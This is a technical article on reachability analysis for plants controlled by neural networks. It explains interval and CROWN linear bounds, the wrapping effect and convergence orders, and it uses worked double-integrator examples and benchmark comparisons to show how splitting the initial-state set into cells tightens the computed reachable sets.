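# Splitting initial-state sets to tighten the reachable sets of neural-network-controlled systems

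## Reachable sets of a plant controlled by a neural network

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that a dynamical system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove safety. If the reachable set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe from every one of those starting states, provided the mathematical model is accurate. The technique is decades old for conventional controllers, but it became much harder when neural networks began to replace them in robots and vehicles. These networks are often trained to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The sets that verification tools compute for such systems tend to be larger than the true ones, and are often too large to prove safety. A standard remedy is to split the set of starting states into small pieces, bound the motion from each piece separately and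 take the union of the results. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares five tools and runs one of them, immrax, on a navigation problem with the starting positions split into a 15 × 15 grid.

### The closed loop

The thing under control, say a vehicle or a robot arm, is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. At each time step the neural network takes the state as its input and returns a control input, and the plant moves to its next state:

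x(t+1) = f(x(t), network(x(t)))

where f stands for the plant's dynamics. This arrangement is a neural feedback loop. Other names are in circulation; Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use the one in their title.

One small plant turns up in paper after paper. The double integrator is a point that moves along a line, with position p and velocity v. The control input u is its acceleration, which stays constant for one second at a time:

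p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + 0.5 u(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

In matrix form this is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A = [[1,1],[0,1]] and B = [0.5,1]. The plant is linear, so any nonlinearity in the loop comes from the network.

The starting state is uncertain because sensors err and vehicles do not always start from the same spot, so the analysis begins with a set X₀ of possible initial states. This set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. The reachable set at time 0, R(0), is X₀, and R(t+1) is the set of all states that the loop can move to in one step from a state in R(t).

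The usual question about these sets is whether the loop reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) poses this reach-avoid question with a goal set G, an unsafe set U that may change with time, and a horizon of N steps. The loop passes if R(N) lies entirely inside G and R(t) does not intersect U at any time from 0 to N. Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly more lenient version in which each starting state may enter the goal at its own time within the horizon.

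Simulation alone cannot prove that the system is safe, because even a thousand safe runs leave infinitely many initial states untested. Computing R(t) exactly would settle the question, but this is infeasible for realistic closed loops. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which makes the network piecewise linear. Each time step can cut the reachable set along the borders between the linear pieces and move the fragments in different directions. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, notes that mixed-integer programming can bound a ReLU network exactly, but that the problem is NP-complete and solve times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

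### What an over-approximation can prove

Verification tools instead compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box or a polytope, that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger. If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set, then neither does R(t), and the loop is safe over the horizon. If they do intersect, the test is inconclusive, because the intersection may or may not contain a state that the loop actually reaches. Similarly, an over-approximation that lies inside G proves that the loop reaches the goal, but the test is inconclusive if part of the over-approximation lies outside G.

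The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a verifier built on it needs a third answer besides yes and no, which Everett lists as "unsure". Changing an "unsure" to a "no" requires finding an actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe set, while changing it to a "yes" requires computing a tighter set. The entire state space is a valid but useless over-approximation of any reachable set. In practice, what matters is the excess width, which is how much wider the computed set is than the true one along each axis.

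### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A propagator is a method that takes a box of states and returns an over-approximation of the states reachable from that box. Bounding the network's possible outputs is the hard part.

The simplest way to bound the control input is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite choices. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the two ends of the new range. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval guaranteed to contain the control input, with very little computation.

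The drawback is that intervals don't record how quantities depend on one another. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) illustrates this with the function (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4], which is exact. For the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives [−2, 4], because it treats the three terms as if they could take their extreme values independently. A neural network adds up many quantities that all depend on the same few inputs, so this effect occurs at every layer.

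Linear bounds keep some of the dependence. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, from 2018. It returns two affine functions of the state that lie below and above the network's output everywhere on the box:

Φx + β ≤ network(x) ≤ Ψx + α

To find them, CROWN uses the range of inputs that each neuron can receive. A ReLU neuron whose input is always positive passes it through unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero, so both are already linear. For an unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign, CROWN bounds the ReLU with one straight line above it and another below. If the input z runs from −1 to 3, for instance, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which meets max(0, z) at both ends of the range. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN then works back from the output to the input through these lines to obtain Φ, β, Ψ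 and α. An affine function reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at the corners, and a short formula gives both values without a search.

### Joining the network to the plant

Such bounds can be used in a closed loop in two ways, with very different results. The first is to reduce the network to a range of possible control inputs and let the plant receive any value in that range from any state. Jafarpour and colleagues observe that this treats the controller as an adversary. A controller brakes when the vehicle is fast and accelerates when it is slow, but the range alone also allows the reverse. The second is to substitute the affine bounds into the plant's equations, so that the state-dependent part of the control input can cancel against the motion it is meant to correct.

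A hand calculation on the double integrator shows the difference. The controller u = −0.5p − v is linear, so its linear bounds coincide and are exact. The initial box has p in [2.5, 3] and v in [−0.25, 0.25], so both widths are 0.5. After each step, we replace the result with the smallest box that the method can guarantee.

| Width of the set | True reachable set | Linear bounds, new box each step | Control range only |
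|---|---|---|---|
| Position, step 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Velocity, step 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Position, step 2 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 3.59 |
| Velocity, step 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3.19 |

After two steps, the true set is narrower than it was at the start because the controller brings the states closer together. The set computed using only the control range has grown about sevenfold in position and would keep growing.

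The same effect is larger with a real network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) compares both variants on the double integrator over five steps, using CROWN to bound the network each time. Error here is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one. Using only the control range gave an error of about 650,000. Substituting the affine bounds into the dynamics reduced the error to 1,590, which is still very loose, and was no slower (0.017 seconds against 0.023).

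### How looseness compounds

The second column of numbers in the table shows that the linear bounds are exact at step 1, but the position interval is 0.25 too wide by step 2. The true set after one step is a slanted parallelogram, and the smallest box around it has corners that no trajectory reaches. The extra width arises because step 2 starts from the whole box, including those corners. Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect, and it occurs even when the whole loop is linear.

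A neural network controller makes the overestimation of reachable sets worse. The propagator of Everett and colleagues runs CROWN on the initial set, computes the extremes of the next state, forms a new set from them and feeds that set back to CROWN. If a set is too wide, more neurons are unstable and CROWN's upper and lower linear bounds are further apart. The next set is then wider still, both because it was computed from an oversized set and because the bounds over that set were looser.

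Several steps can also be bounded jointly, without enclosing the state in a box between them. Akinwande and colleagues call this symbolic computation, and use it to limit the excess that builds up in step-by-step, or concrete, computation. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) groups symbolic computation with partitioning, because both give tighter sets but require more computation than one-step methods. Plain recursion therefore remains common, with effort going into tightening the single step. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies its bounds in this way to a quadrotor with six state variables, building a polyhedron for the next time step and propagating it onwards for ten steps.

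### Splitting the initial set

Partitioning splits X₀ into cells, runs the propagator on each cell over the whole horizon, and takes the union of the resulting sets at each time. Smaller cells give tighter sets, and how quickly the sets tighten as the cells shrink depends on the propagator.

The union is sound for any partition, meaning that it contains the whole reachable set at time t. Every initial state x lies in at least one cell, and the set that the propagator returns for that cell at time t contains the state that the closed-loop system reaches from x at that time.

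The proof is valid as long as the cells cover X₀ and the propagator is sound. The cells may overlap or differ in size, and an algorithm can choose them by guessing or by random simulation. A poor choice will waste time or leave the result loose, but it cannot invalidate the proof.

The union also never has to be simplified into one shape. It misses the unsafe set exactly when each cell's reachable set does, so a tool can check the cells one at a time. Drawing a single box around all the reachable sets would bring back some of the surplus. Splitting also helps under the lenient reach condition of Akinwande and colleagues, because cells near the goal and cells far from it can satisfy the condition at different times, while a single set for all of X₀ would have to fit inside the goal at one moment.

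Soundness does not depend on where the cuts fall, so separate software can choose them. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) made this separation explicit, at first for networks without a plant. A propagator bounds the network's output for one cell, and a partitioner chooses which cells to split, calling the propagator as often as needed. An analyser wraps both and specifies the shape of the desired output set and the stopping rule.

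Researchers had until then developed partitioners and bounding methods separately, and the best partitioner of the time used interval bounds. Treating both as interchangeable parts reduced the error. On a model of a two-joint robot arm, with two seconds of computing time, a better partitioner cut the error by 80% with the same interval bounds and by 96% with CROWN instead.

The 2021 paper on feedback loops extended the scheme to plants controlled by a neural network. Its propagator takes a cell, the plant's dynamics, the network and a horizon, and returns one set per time step. Both the semidefinite-programming method of Hu and colleagues and the faster linear method of Everett and colleagues can serve as the propagator, so Everett and colleagues could run both on the same partition of 16 cells.

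### One plant, several benchmarks

Experiments on the double integrator use the same equations but differ in their networks, initial sets and numbers of steps. Hu and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons on 2,420 samples from a model predictive controller, which re-plans several steps ahead at every step. They asked whether every initial state with p in [2.5, 3] and v in [−0.25, 0.25] reaches a small box around the origin in six steps. Everett and colleagues trained their own network with two layers of 5 neurons, ran it for five steps and used more than one initial set. Jafarpour and colleagues used Hu's initial set with five steps and a network of 10 and 5 neurons. They attribute this network to Everett and colleagues' 2021 paper, but that paper's main comparison reports layers of 5 and 5.

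The measures also differ between papers. Everett's linear method with 16 cells has an "error" of 34 in the 2021 paper, which is a ratio to the sampled set, and an "area" of 0.010 in Jafarpour's, which is the area in the plane of position and velocity. Its running time is 0.26 seconds in the 2021 paper and 3.1 seconds in Jafarpour's, probably because the later test called a linear-programming solver while the earlier one used the closed formula. With the solver, the running time in the 2021 paper is 3.3 seconds. Comparisons between methods are therefore valid within each of these papers but not across them.

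## Why bounds computed on smaller cells are tighter

A loop with one state variable and one neuron is small enough to work through by hand. Let the next state be

x(t+1) = x(t) − ReLU(x(t))

and let the starting set be [−1, 1]. A negative state stays where it is. A positive state meets a control of its own size and moves to zero. The true image is therefore [−1, 0], which has width 1.

### A loop with one neuron

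The first propagator to consider uses only the range of the control. When the state lies in [−1, 1], the control lies in [0, 1]. The propagator treats the two as independent, so subtracting the control from the state gives [−2, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. Reaching −2 would require a state of −1 and a control of 1 at the same time, but the control equals 1 only when the state does. All of the excess width comes from ignoring how the control depends on the state. A better bound on the network's output would not help, because the range [0, 1] is already exact.

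Smaller cells give tighter bounds because the state varies less within each one, so impossible combinations of state and control widen the bound less. On a cell of width h to the right of zero, state and control both range over the same interval of length h, so the bound on their difference is [−h, h] wherever the cell is. To the left of zero, the control is zero and the bound is exact. Two, four and eight equal cells give the unions [−1, 1], [−1, 0.5] and [−1, 0.25], so the excess halves each time the cell width halves.

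Linear bounds keep the link between the ReLU's output and x. On [−1, 1], we can bound the ReLU above by the line 0.5(x + 1) and below by the line 0. Substituting these lines into the loop shows that the next state is between 0.5x − 0.5 and x, so it lies in [−1, 1]. Splitting the interval at zero makes the ReLU linear on each cell, and the union of the two reachable sets is then exactly [−1, 0].

| Equal cells | Control range only | Excess | Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | Excess |
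|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 1] | 2 | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| 2 | [−1, 1] | 1 | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| 3 | [−1, 0.67] | 0.67 | [−1, 0.33] | 0.33 |
| 4 | [−1, 0.5] | 0.5 | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| 5 | [−1, 0.4] | 0.4 | [−1, 0.2] | 0.2 |
| 8 | [−1, 0.25] | 0.25 | [−1, 0] | 0 |

With linear bounds, three equal cells give a looser result than two. The ReLU has its kink at zero, and an even number of equal cells puts a boundary there. With an odd number, one cell straddles zero and accounts for all of the remaining excess.

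The bounds also depend on the slope of the lower line. A slope of 1 would have given the exact answer without any split, because x − x is zero. But no single slope is best for every loop. For x + ReLU(x) on the same interval, the true image is [−1, 2], which a slope of 0 gives exactly, while a slope of 1 gives [−2, 2].

Because the bounds depend on the lower slope, a smaller cell can give a looser bound if the slope changes. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, remark that smaller input intervals give tighter linear bounds on the network, which is true if the lower slope stays fixed. But CROWN usually uses slope 1 if the positive part of the neuron's input range is longer than the negative part, and slope 0 otherwise. For x + ReLU(x) on [−1, 0.9], this rule gives slope 0 and a lower bound of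 −1. On the smaller cell [−0.8, 0.9], it gives slope 1 and the lower bound drops to −1.6. A propagator can avoid this by keeping the tighter of the new bound and the one from the larger cell.

Plain interval evaluation never has this problem. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that, for a ReLU network, the interval computed on a cell always lies inside the interval computed on any larger cell that contains it.

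### Linear and quadratic convergence

The rate at which the excess shrinks depends on the bounding method. A method has convergence order p if each end of the computed interval differs from the same end of the true interval by at most a constant times the cell width to the power p. The constant may depend on the function and on the region that contains the cells, but not on the cell. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the order this way in *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order*. They give order 1 in general for plain interval evaluation and order 2 for centred forms, which expand the function around the middle of the cell.

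Both results are old. Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, trace the first to Ramon Moore, who also showed that interval evaluation is exact if each variable occurs only once in the formula. In x/(1 − x), x occurs twice, and interval evaluation on [2, 3] gives [−3, −1], while the true range is [−2, −1.5]. Rewriting the function as 1/(1/x − 1) leaves a single x and gives the true range. Few formulas can be rewritten this way, and the formula for a neural feedback loop is not one of them.

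Splitting tightens the bounds without rewriting the expression being evaluated. If one divides every axis into k equal pieces, applies plain interval evaluation to each cell, and takes the union of the results, the error is at most a constant divided by k.

Wang and colleagues extend this to ReLU networks. In their example, a small network steers an aircraft away from an intruder. The inputs are the distance x in [4, 6] and the approach angle y in [1, 5], and the output is the steering angle, which should not exceed 20. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and the other x + y. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is their difference, x + 2y, with a true range of [6, 16]. Interval evaluation gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, and hence [0, 22] for the difference, which is too loose to prove the property. Bisecting the range of y tightens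 this to [2, 20], which proves it. Bisecting the ranges of both inputs gives [3, 19], which halves the excess width over the true range from 12 to 6.

Wang and colleagues bound the excess by 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the input box, N is the number of pieces per axis, and L is a number such that the output interval is never more than L times as wide as the input. Splitting a box with d inputs this way takes N^d cells. L is a property of the interval evaluation, not of the network, so an output that changes slowly with the input does not guarantee the fast convergence they expect. For example, the functions 2x − x and 101x − 100x both have slope 1, but L is 3 for the first and 201 for the second.

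As the interval narrows, the error of a centred form shrinks faster than that of plain interval evaluation. Alefeld and Mayer's example is x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. On [0.4, 0.6] its true range is [0.24, 0.25], but plain evaluation gives [0.04, 0.44]. Rewriting the function as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)(x − 0.5) and multiplying the two brackets as if they were independent gives [0.24, 0.26]. Halving the interval to [0.45, 0.55] cuts the larger endpoint error from 0.2 to 0.1 for plain evaluation and from 0.01 to 0.0025 for the centred form.

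The mean-value form, for example, bounds a function by its value at the centre of the cell plus the range of its slope multiplied by the distance from the centre. If the function is smooth, both the variation in slope and the distance from the centre are proportional to the cell width. The error is the product of the two, so halving the cell width divides the error by four.

Linear bounds on a smooth function converge at the same rate, because a smooth curve departs from a straight line in proportion to the square of the distance covered. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, prove a version of this for networks whose activation functions are polynomials of degree n. The vertical gap between their parallel upper and lower lines is at most

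n / (4(n − 1)) · Γ · w²

where w is the width of the neuron's input interval and Γ is a bound on the curvature. They also show that the gap for the whole network is a weighted sum of the gaps at its neurons, each weight being the strength with which the output depends on that neuron. The neurons' input intervals shrink in proportion to the cell, so as long as the weights stay bounded, the gap for the network shrinks quadratically too.

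Splitting a large cell can also be more effective than refining the computation on the whole cell. *Linear Optimization of Polynomials and Rational Functions over Boxes* (2019) compares the two approaches for tightening an affine lower bound on a polynomial. Raising the degree of the representation used to compute the bound reduces the error only linearly, whereas bisecting the box along every axis reduces it with the square of the edge length.

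Zhang and colleagues achieve convergence orders above 2 by splitting a function into a simple part, whose range they can compute almost exactly, and a small remainder. In their experiments with functions of two variables, order 3 was the best compromise between tightness and the amount of computation per evaluation.

On some cells, the excess disappears. If the slope with respect to each variable keeps the same sign throughout a cell, the function takes its extreme values at corners, and evaluating those corners gives the exact range. The function x − x² rises up to 0.5 and falls after it, so one cut at 0.5 makes the range over [0, 1] exact. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (2021) gives a method that uses this fact and adds a correction where a slope changes sign. If the slope lies between a negative number a and a positive number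 b, the correction is the cell width times the smaller of |a| and |b|. For a smooth function on a small cell, a and b are proportional to the width, so the correction is again quadratic in the width.

### Networks with kinks

The quadratic law fails exactly where ReLU networks bend. According to *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981), the mean-value form has order 2 when the interval of slopes is no wider than a constant times the width of the cell. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so on any cell that contains this kink, the interval of slopes is [0, 1], however small the cell is.

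The loss has a simple formula. Let the input of an unstable neuron range over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The tightest upper line, which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives in this form, is

u(z − l) / (u − l)

It joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) and encloses a triangle together with the ReLU. The triangle is highest at the kink, where the line lies

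−lu / (u − l)

above the true output of zero. For a given width u − l, this gap is largest when the kink is in the middle, and it then equals (u − l)/4. On [−1, 1] it is 0.5. On [−0.1, 1.9], which is just as wide, it is only 0.095.

Using a single lower line adds another error. With slope 0, the line is too low by u at the right-hand end, and with slope 1, it is too low by −l at the left-hand end. This error caused the excess in the worked example, not the triangle gap. Choosing the better of the two slopes limits it to half the width of the range. Both errors shrink in proportion to the width as long as the kink stays near the middle of the range, so the order at a kink is 1.

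The linear bounds on a ReLU neuron are exact if the neuron is stable, meaning its input cannot change sign within the cell, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If every neuron is stable on a cell, the whole network is an affine function there and CROWN reproduces it exactly.

With a fine enough grid, most cells contain no kink. With two state variables, the kink of a first-layer neuron is a straight line across the plane. A line can cross at most 2k − 1 cells of a k × k grid, which is 19 out of 100 cells for k = 10 and 199 out of 10,000 for k = 100. The kinks of ten first-layer neurons can therefore touch every cell of the coarser grid, but at most a fifth of the cells in the finer one.

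The kinks of deeper neurons follow bent lines because the layers before them are piecewise linear. A propagator also has only computed bounds on these neurons' inputs, so it can treat a stable neuron as unstable if the bounds are loose. Splitting also helps with this, because tighter bounds on the early layers make it possible to identify more of the later neurons as stable.

A remaining straddling cell does not necessarily loosen the final result. Its computed set is too wide, but the surplus may lie inside the sets of neighbouring cells, where it does not enlarge the union. In the worked example with the control range only, each cell to the right of zero has a computed width of 2h and a true image of width zero. Half of that surplus lies below zero, where the images of the negative cells already lie, so the union is too wide by only h.

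For a network with one hidden layer, placing every cut on a kink removes the error entirely. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that the linear relaxation is exact when the inputs are divided according to the sign of every neuron's input. With m neurons, this gives up to 2^m pieces, but many of them are empty. For example, ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than 2^10 = 1,024. However, the pieces are polygons with slanted sides, which a propagator for boxes cannot use directly.

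A weaker guarantee holds for cells chosen without regard to the kinks. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves that, for one-layer networks, the gap between the relaxation and the true optimum tends to zero as the diameter of the largest cell does. The proof assumes that a single constant limits how fast the relaxation can change on every possible cell.

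### Carrying the error through time

The analysis so far covers a single step. Over several steps, the wrapping effect also widens the bounds, and this excess has order 1 even in a loop with no kinks or curvature. In the double integrator with a linear controller, it made the position interval 0.25 too wide at the second step. Splitting the initial box into 2 × 2 cells, each half as wide along both axes, reduces that excess to 0.125. A propagator with order 2 over a single step therefore has order 1 over a longer horizon if it encloses the reachable set in a new box at every step.

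*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a bound that combines all of these sources of error. The plant's state x changes in continuous time, at a rate that depends on x, the control u and a disturbance w (such as wind) with known lower and upper limits.

The theorem applies to propagators that use mixed monotone bounds. Such a propagator tracks the lower and upper corners of a box over time. A decomposition function gives each corner's rate of change. When the two corners coincide, this rate equals the plant's true rate of change. When they differ, the lower corner's rate is low enough and the upper corner's rate is high enough that no trajectory can leave the box. Together, the two corners form the state of an embedding system with twice as many variables as the plant, and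 simulating one trajectory of that system encloses all trajectories that start in the cell.

Let r(t) be the largest distance, along any axis, between a corner of the box and some true trajectory inside it. The theorem states that

r(t) ≤ e^(ct) r(0) + ℓᵤ ε (e^(ct) − 1)/c + ℓ_w δ (e^(ct) − 1)/c

Here ε is the largest error of the network bounds at any single state, and δ is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and the limits of its range. The constants ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the embedding system responds to changes in the control and in the disturbance. (The published statement prints ℓᵤ in both places, but the proof derives ℓ_w for the disturbance.) The number c limits how fast the corners can move apart. Each row of the embedding system's Jacobian matrix has a sum, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries, and c is the largest such sum over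 all rows and over the region that the boxes sweep. The box then expands by a factor of at most e^c per unit of time. If c is negative, the box contracts.

The proof compares the movement of the corners with that of the true trajectory and separates the difference into three parts. The existing distance contributes at most c·r to the growth rate of r, the network bounds at most ℓᵤε, and the disturbance limits at most ℓ_wδ. The Grönwall–Bellman inequality turns this limit on the growth rate into the formula above.

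The theorem of Harapanahalli and colleagues assumes that the network updates the control continuously. Their algorithm and experiments hold the control constant between sampling times, as most real controllers do, so the formula explains those results but does not strictly apply to them. The formula also bounds the total width of the computed set, not how much wider it is than the true set. Even a perfect propagator would have a positive r(t), because the true set itself has width.

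For the trajectory that starts at the centre of a cell, r(0) is half the cell's width, so halving the cell's width along each axis also halves the term e^(ct) r(0). When c is positive, however, the factor e^(ct) grows with time and can outweigh this reduction. For example, a point moves in a circle if x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁. This system has no network or disturbance, and c is 1. After one full turn, at time 2π, the true set has returned to its original position and shape, but the computed box is e^(2π), or about 535, times as wide as the original set. Keeping the boxes no wider than the original set at the end of the turn would require cells about 535 times narrower along both axes, or about 287,000 cells.

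Splitting usually lowers c as well. Since c is a worst case over the whole region the boxes sweep, a smaller cell avoids some of the places where trajectories spread fastest, and different cells get different values. An algorithm can exploit this difference by splitting again only where and when the boxes grow. Calculating c exactly is difficult, but Harapanahalli and colleagues give an upper estimate, which is the plant's own rate plus ℓᵤ times a Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. This estimate is never lower than the plant's own rate, so it does not account for a controller pulling trajectories together.

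How fast the network-bound error ε shrinks depends on the activation. Halving the cell's width divides ε by about four for smooth activations. For ReLU networks, ε falls roughly in proportion to the width on cells with unstable neurons and is zero on cells without any. CROWN must be rerun on each smaller cell to get this improvement. If the propagator splits a box but reuses the linear bounds from the larger one, r(0) falls but ε does not. Such errors accumulate over time by the factor (e^(ct) − 1)/c, which for c = 1 is 1.7 after one unit of time and 19 after three. For c = −1, the factor never exceeds 1.

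The disturbance term does not shrink in this way, because the same disturbance range applies to every cell. Splitting that range would not help either. The analysis of one cell covers an initial state for the whole horizon, but a disturbance can move from one piece of its range to another at any moment, so the pieces would have to be recombined at every instant. An unknown constant, such as the vehicle's mass, can be treated as an additional state variable and its range split like any other. With a varying disturbance, even a cell containing a single initial state produces a box of positive width, and part of that width is real because the disturbance does push trajectories apart.

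## Uniform grids

The simplest partitioner cuts the initial set into equal boxes before any propagation begins. In Everett and colleagues' closed-loop version, the user chooses a number of pieces r_k for each axis k, which makes r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ cells for a plant with n state variables. The algorithm then runs the propagator on each cell over the whole horizon and takes the union of the resulting sets at each time step.

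### Four cells by hand

The double integrator with the linear controller u = −0.5p − v is again small enough to follow on paper. Substituting the controller into the plant gives

p(t+1) = 0.75 p(t) + 0.5 v(t)
v(t+1) = −0.5 p(t)

The initial box has p in [2.5, 3] and v in [−0.25, 0.25]. Splitting each axis into two pieces gives four cells, and the propagator encloses each cell's result in a new box after every step.

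| Initial cell (position; velocity) | Position, step 1 | Velocity, step 1 | Position, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2.5, 2.75]; [−0.25, 0] | [1.750, 2.063] | [−1.375, −1.25] | [0.625, 0.922] |
| [2.75, 3]; [−0.25, 0] | [1.938, 2.250] | [−1.5, −1.375] | [0.703, 1.000] |
| [2.5, 2.75]; [0, 0.25] | [1.875, 2.188] | [−1.375, −1.25] | [0.719, 1.016] |
| [2.75, 3]; [0, 0.25] | [2.063, 2.375] | [−1.5, −1.375] | [0.797, 1.094] |

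At step 1, the bounds are already exact without splitting, so the four position intervals together cover the same [1.75, 2.375] as the unsplit box. Splitting tightens the bounds at step 2. Without it, the propagator combines any position in [1.75, 2.375] with any velocity in [−1.5, −1.25] and obtains [0.563, 1.156]. With four cells, it combines a position only with velocities that the same cell can produce, and the union is [0.625, 1.094]. The true interval is [0.688, 1.031].

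### Runtime and parallel computation

The computation for each cell does not depend on the results for any other cell, so a computer can process the cells in any order or in parallel, and can delete a cell's reachable sets as soon as it has checked them against the unsafe set. Parallel hardware shortens the running time but does not reduce the total computation, which is the number of cells times the computation for one cell.

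With linear bounds, the computation for one cell hardly depends on the cell's size, since the same matrix operations run whatever the numbers are. Runtime should then be proportional to the number of cells, and the measurements of Everett and colleagues agree. These are their times in seconds when a closed formula gives the extremes of each set:

| Plant | 1 cell | 4 cells | 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
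| Double integrator, 2 states | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.265 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 0.110 | 0.432 | 1.738 |

Replacing the formula with a linear-programming solver made the quadrotor runs about 20 times slower, but 16 cells still took 16 times as long as one. The paper reports only computation time for the quadrotor, not tightness. Sixteen cells are too few to split all six of the quadrotor's axes, since one cut per axis makes 2⁶ = 64 cells.

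Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, point out that many tools that search for an exact answer about the network run faster on smaller input regions, so many small queries need not take longer than a few large ones.

### Sixteen cells on the double integrator

Everett and colleagues also measured how much splitting tightens the reachable sets. They used two propagators, their own linear method, Reach-LP, and the semidefinite-programming method of Hu and colleagues, Reach-SDP. They ran each on the double integrator for five steps, once on the whole initial set and once on the set split into 16 cells.

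| Propagator | Cells | Error | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 34 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 207 | 42.6 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 12 | 670 |

The error again compares the area of the computed set with the area of the box around sampled states, so it is much larger than the corresponding ratio of widths. An error of 1,590 means the computed set is about 40 times as wide as the sampled box along each axis (using the geometric mean of the two axes), and an error of 34 means it is about 6 times as wide. The ratio is also large because the controller pulls the states together, which makes the sampled box small by the end. Samples can miss the extreme states but cannot lie outside the true set, so the ratio may slightly overstate the looseness.

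Splitting multiplied both runtimes by almost 16, but it cut the error of Reach-LP by a factor of 47 and that of Reach-SDP by a factor of 17. Reach-LP on 16 cells was about six times tighter than Reach-SDP on one, and took less than a hundredth of the time. The paper's main practical result was that running a fast, loose propagator on many cells gave tighter bounds in less time than running a slow, tight one once. Reach-SDP on 16 cells was still the tightest of the four, but it took 670 seconds, in which Reach-LP could have processed roughly 40,000 cells, or a 200 × 200 grid.

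The runtime gap between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP grows with network depth. With ten hidden layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds on the unsplit set, so 16 cells would take over three and a half hours. Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds on every network tested, so 16 cells would take at most about 12 seconds.

A fixed grid can also fail. The navigation benchmark in *Closing the Loop* has four state variables, but heading and speed start at exactly zero, so only the two position coordinates are uncertain, each over an interval of width 0.2. The 15 × 15 grid used by immrax cuts each interval into pieces about 0.013 wide. After 30 steps the result was still inconclusive, both for the ordinary controller and for one trained to be robust. Another tool, CORA, proved both cases. It splits the initial set recursively and represents sets as zonotopes, which can tilt. Tilting probably matters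 here because the set rotates as the robot turns, and boxes enclose rotated sets poorly.

### Grids over the whole state space

The grids so far divide only the initial set. Another family of methods divides every state that the plant might ever occupy. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, had already cut the network's input set into boxes and alternated between bounding the network and bounding the plant. Julian and Kochenderfer turned the idea into a computation on a fixed set of cells:

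1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verification tool to find every action that the controller might choose in it.
3. Use the plant's equations to bound the region that those actions can lead to in one step.
4. Record every cell that this region overlaps as a possible successor.

The result is a finite graph, and reachability analysis becomes a search through it. The cells reachable at time t + 1 are the successors of those reachable at time t.

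With this arrangement, the tool analyses the network only once per cell, whatever the horizon and the initial set. On Julian and Kochenderfer's first example, the network analysis took 73 seconds with the faster of two complete tools and 16 hours with the slower, while following the graph took a couple of seconds. The number of sets cannot exceed the number of cells. Once the collection of reachable cells stops changing from one step to the next, it contains the reachable set at all later times, a guarantee that a grid on the initial set cannot provide by itself.

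The disadvantage is that step 4 counts a whole cell as reachable even if the computed region overlaps only a corner of it, and the next step starts from the whole cell. The graph therefore contains spurious transitions, which no trajectory follows.

In the double integrator example, suppose the same 0.25 × 0.25 cells now cover the whole plane. At step 1, the four boxes in the table span positions from 1.75 to 2.375, but the cells they overlap extend to 2.5. The propagator restarts from three full cells, which gives a position interval of [0.563, 1.25] at step 2.

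| Method | Width of the position interval, step 2 |
|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.34 |
| 2 × 2 grid on the initial set | 0.47 |
| No splitting | 0.59 |
| Same cells over the whole state space | 0.69 |

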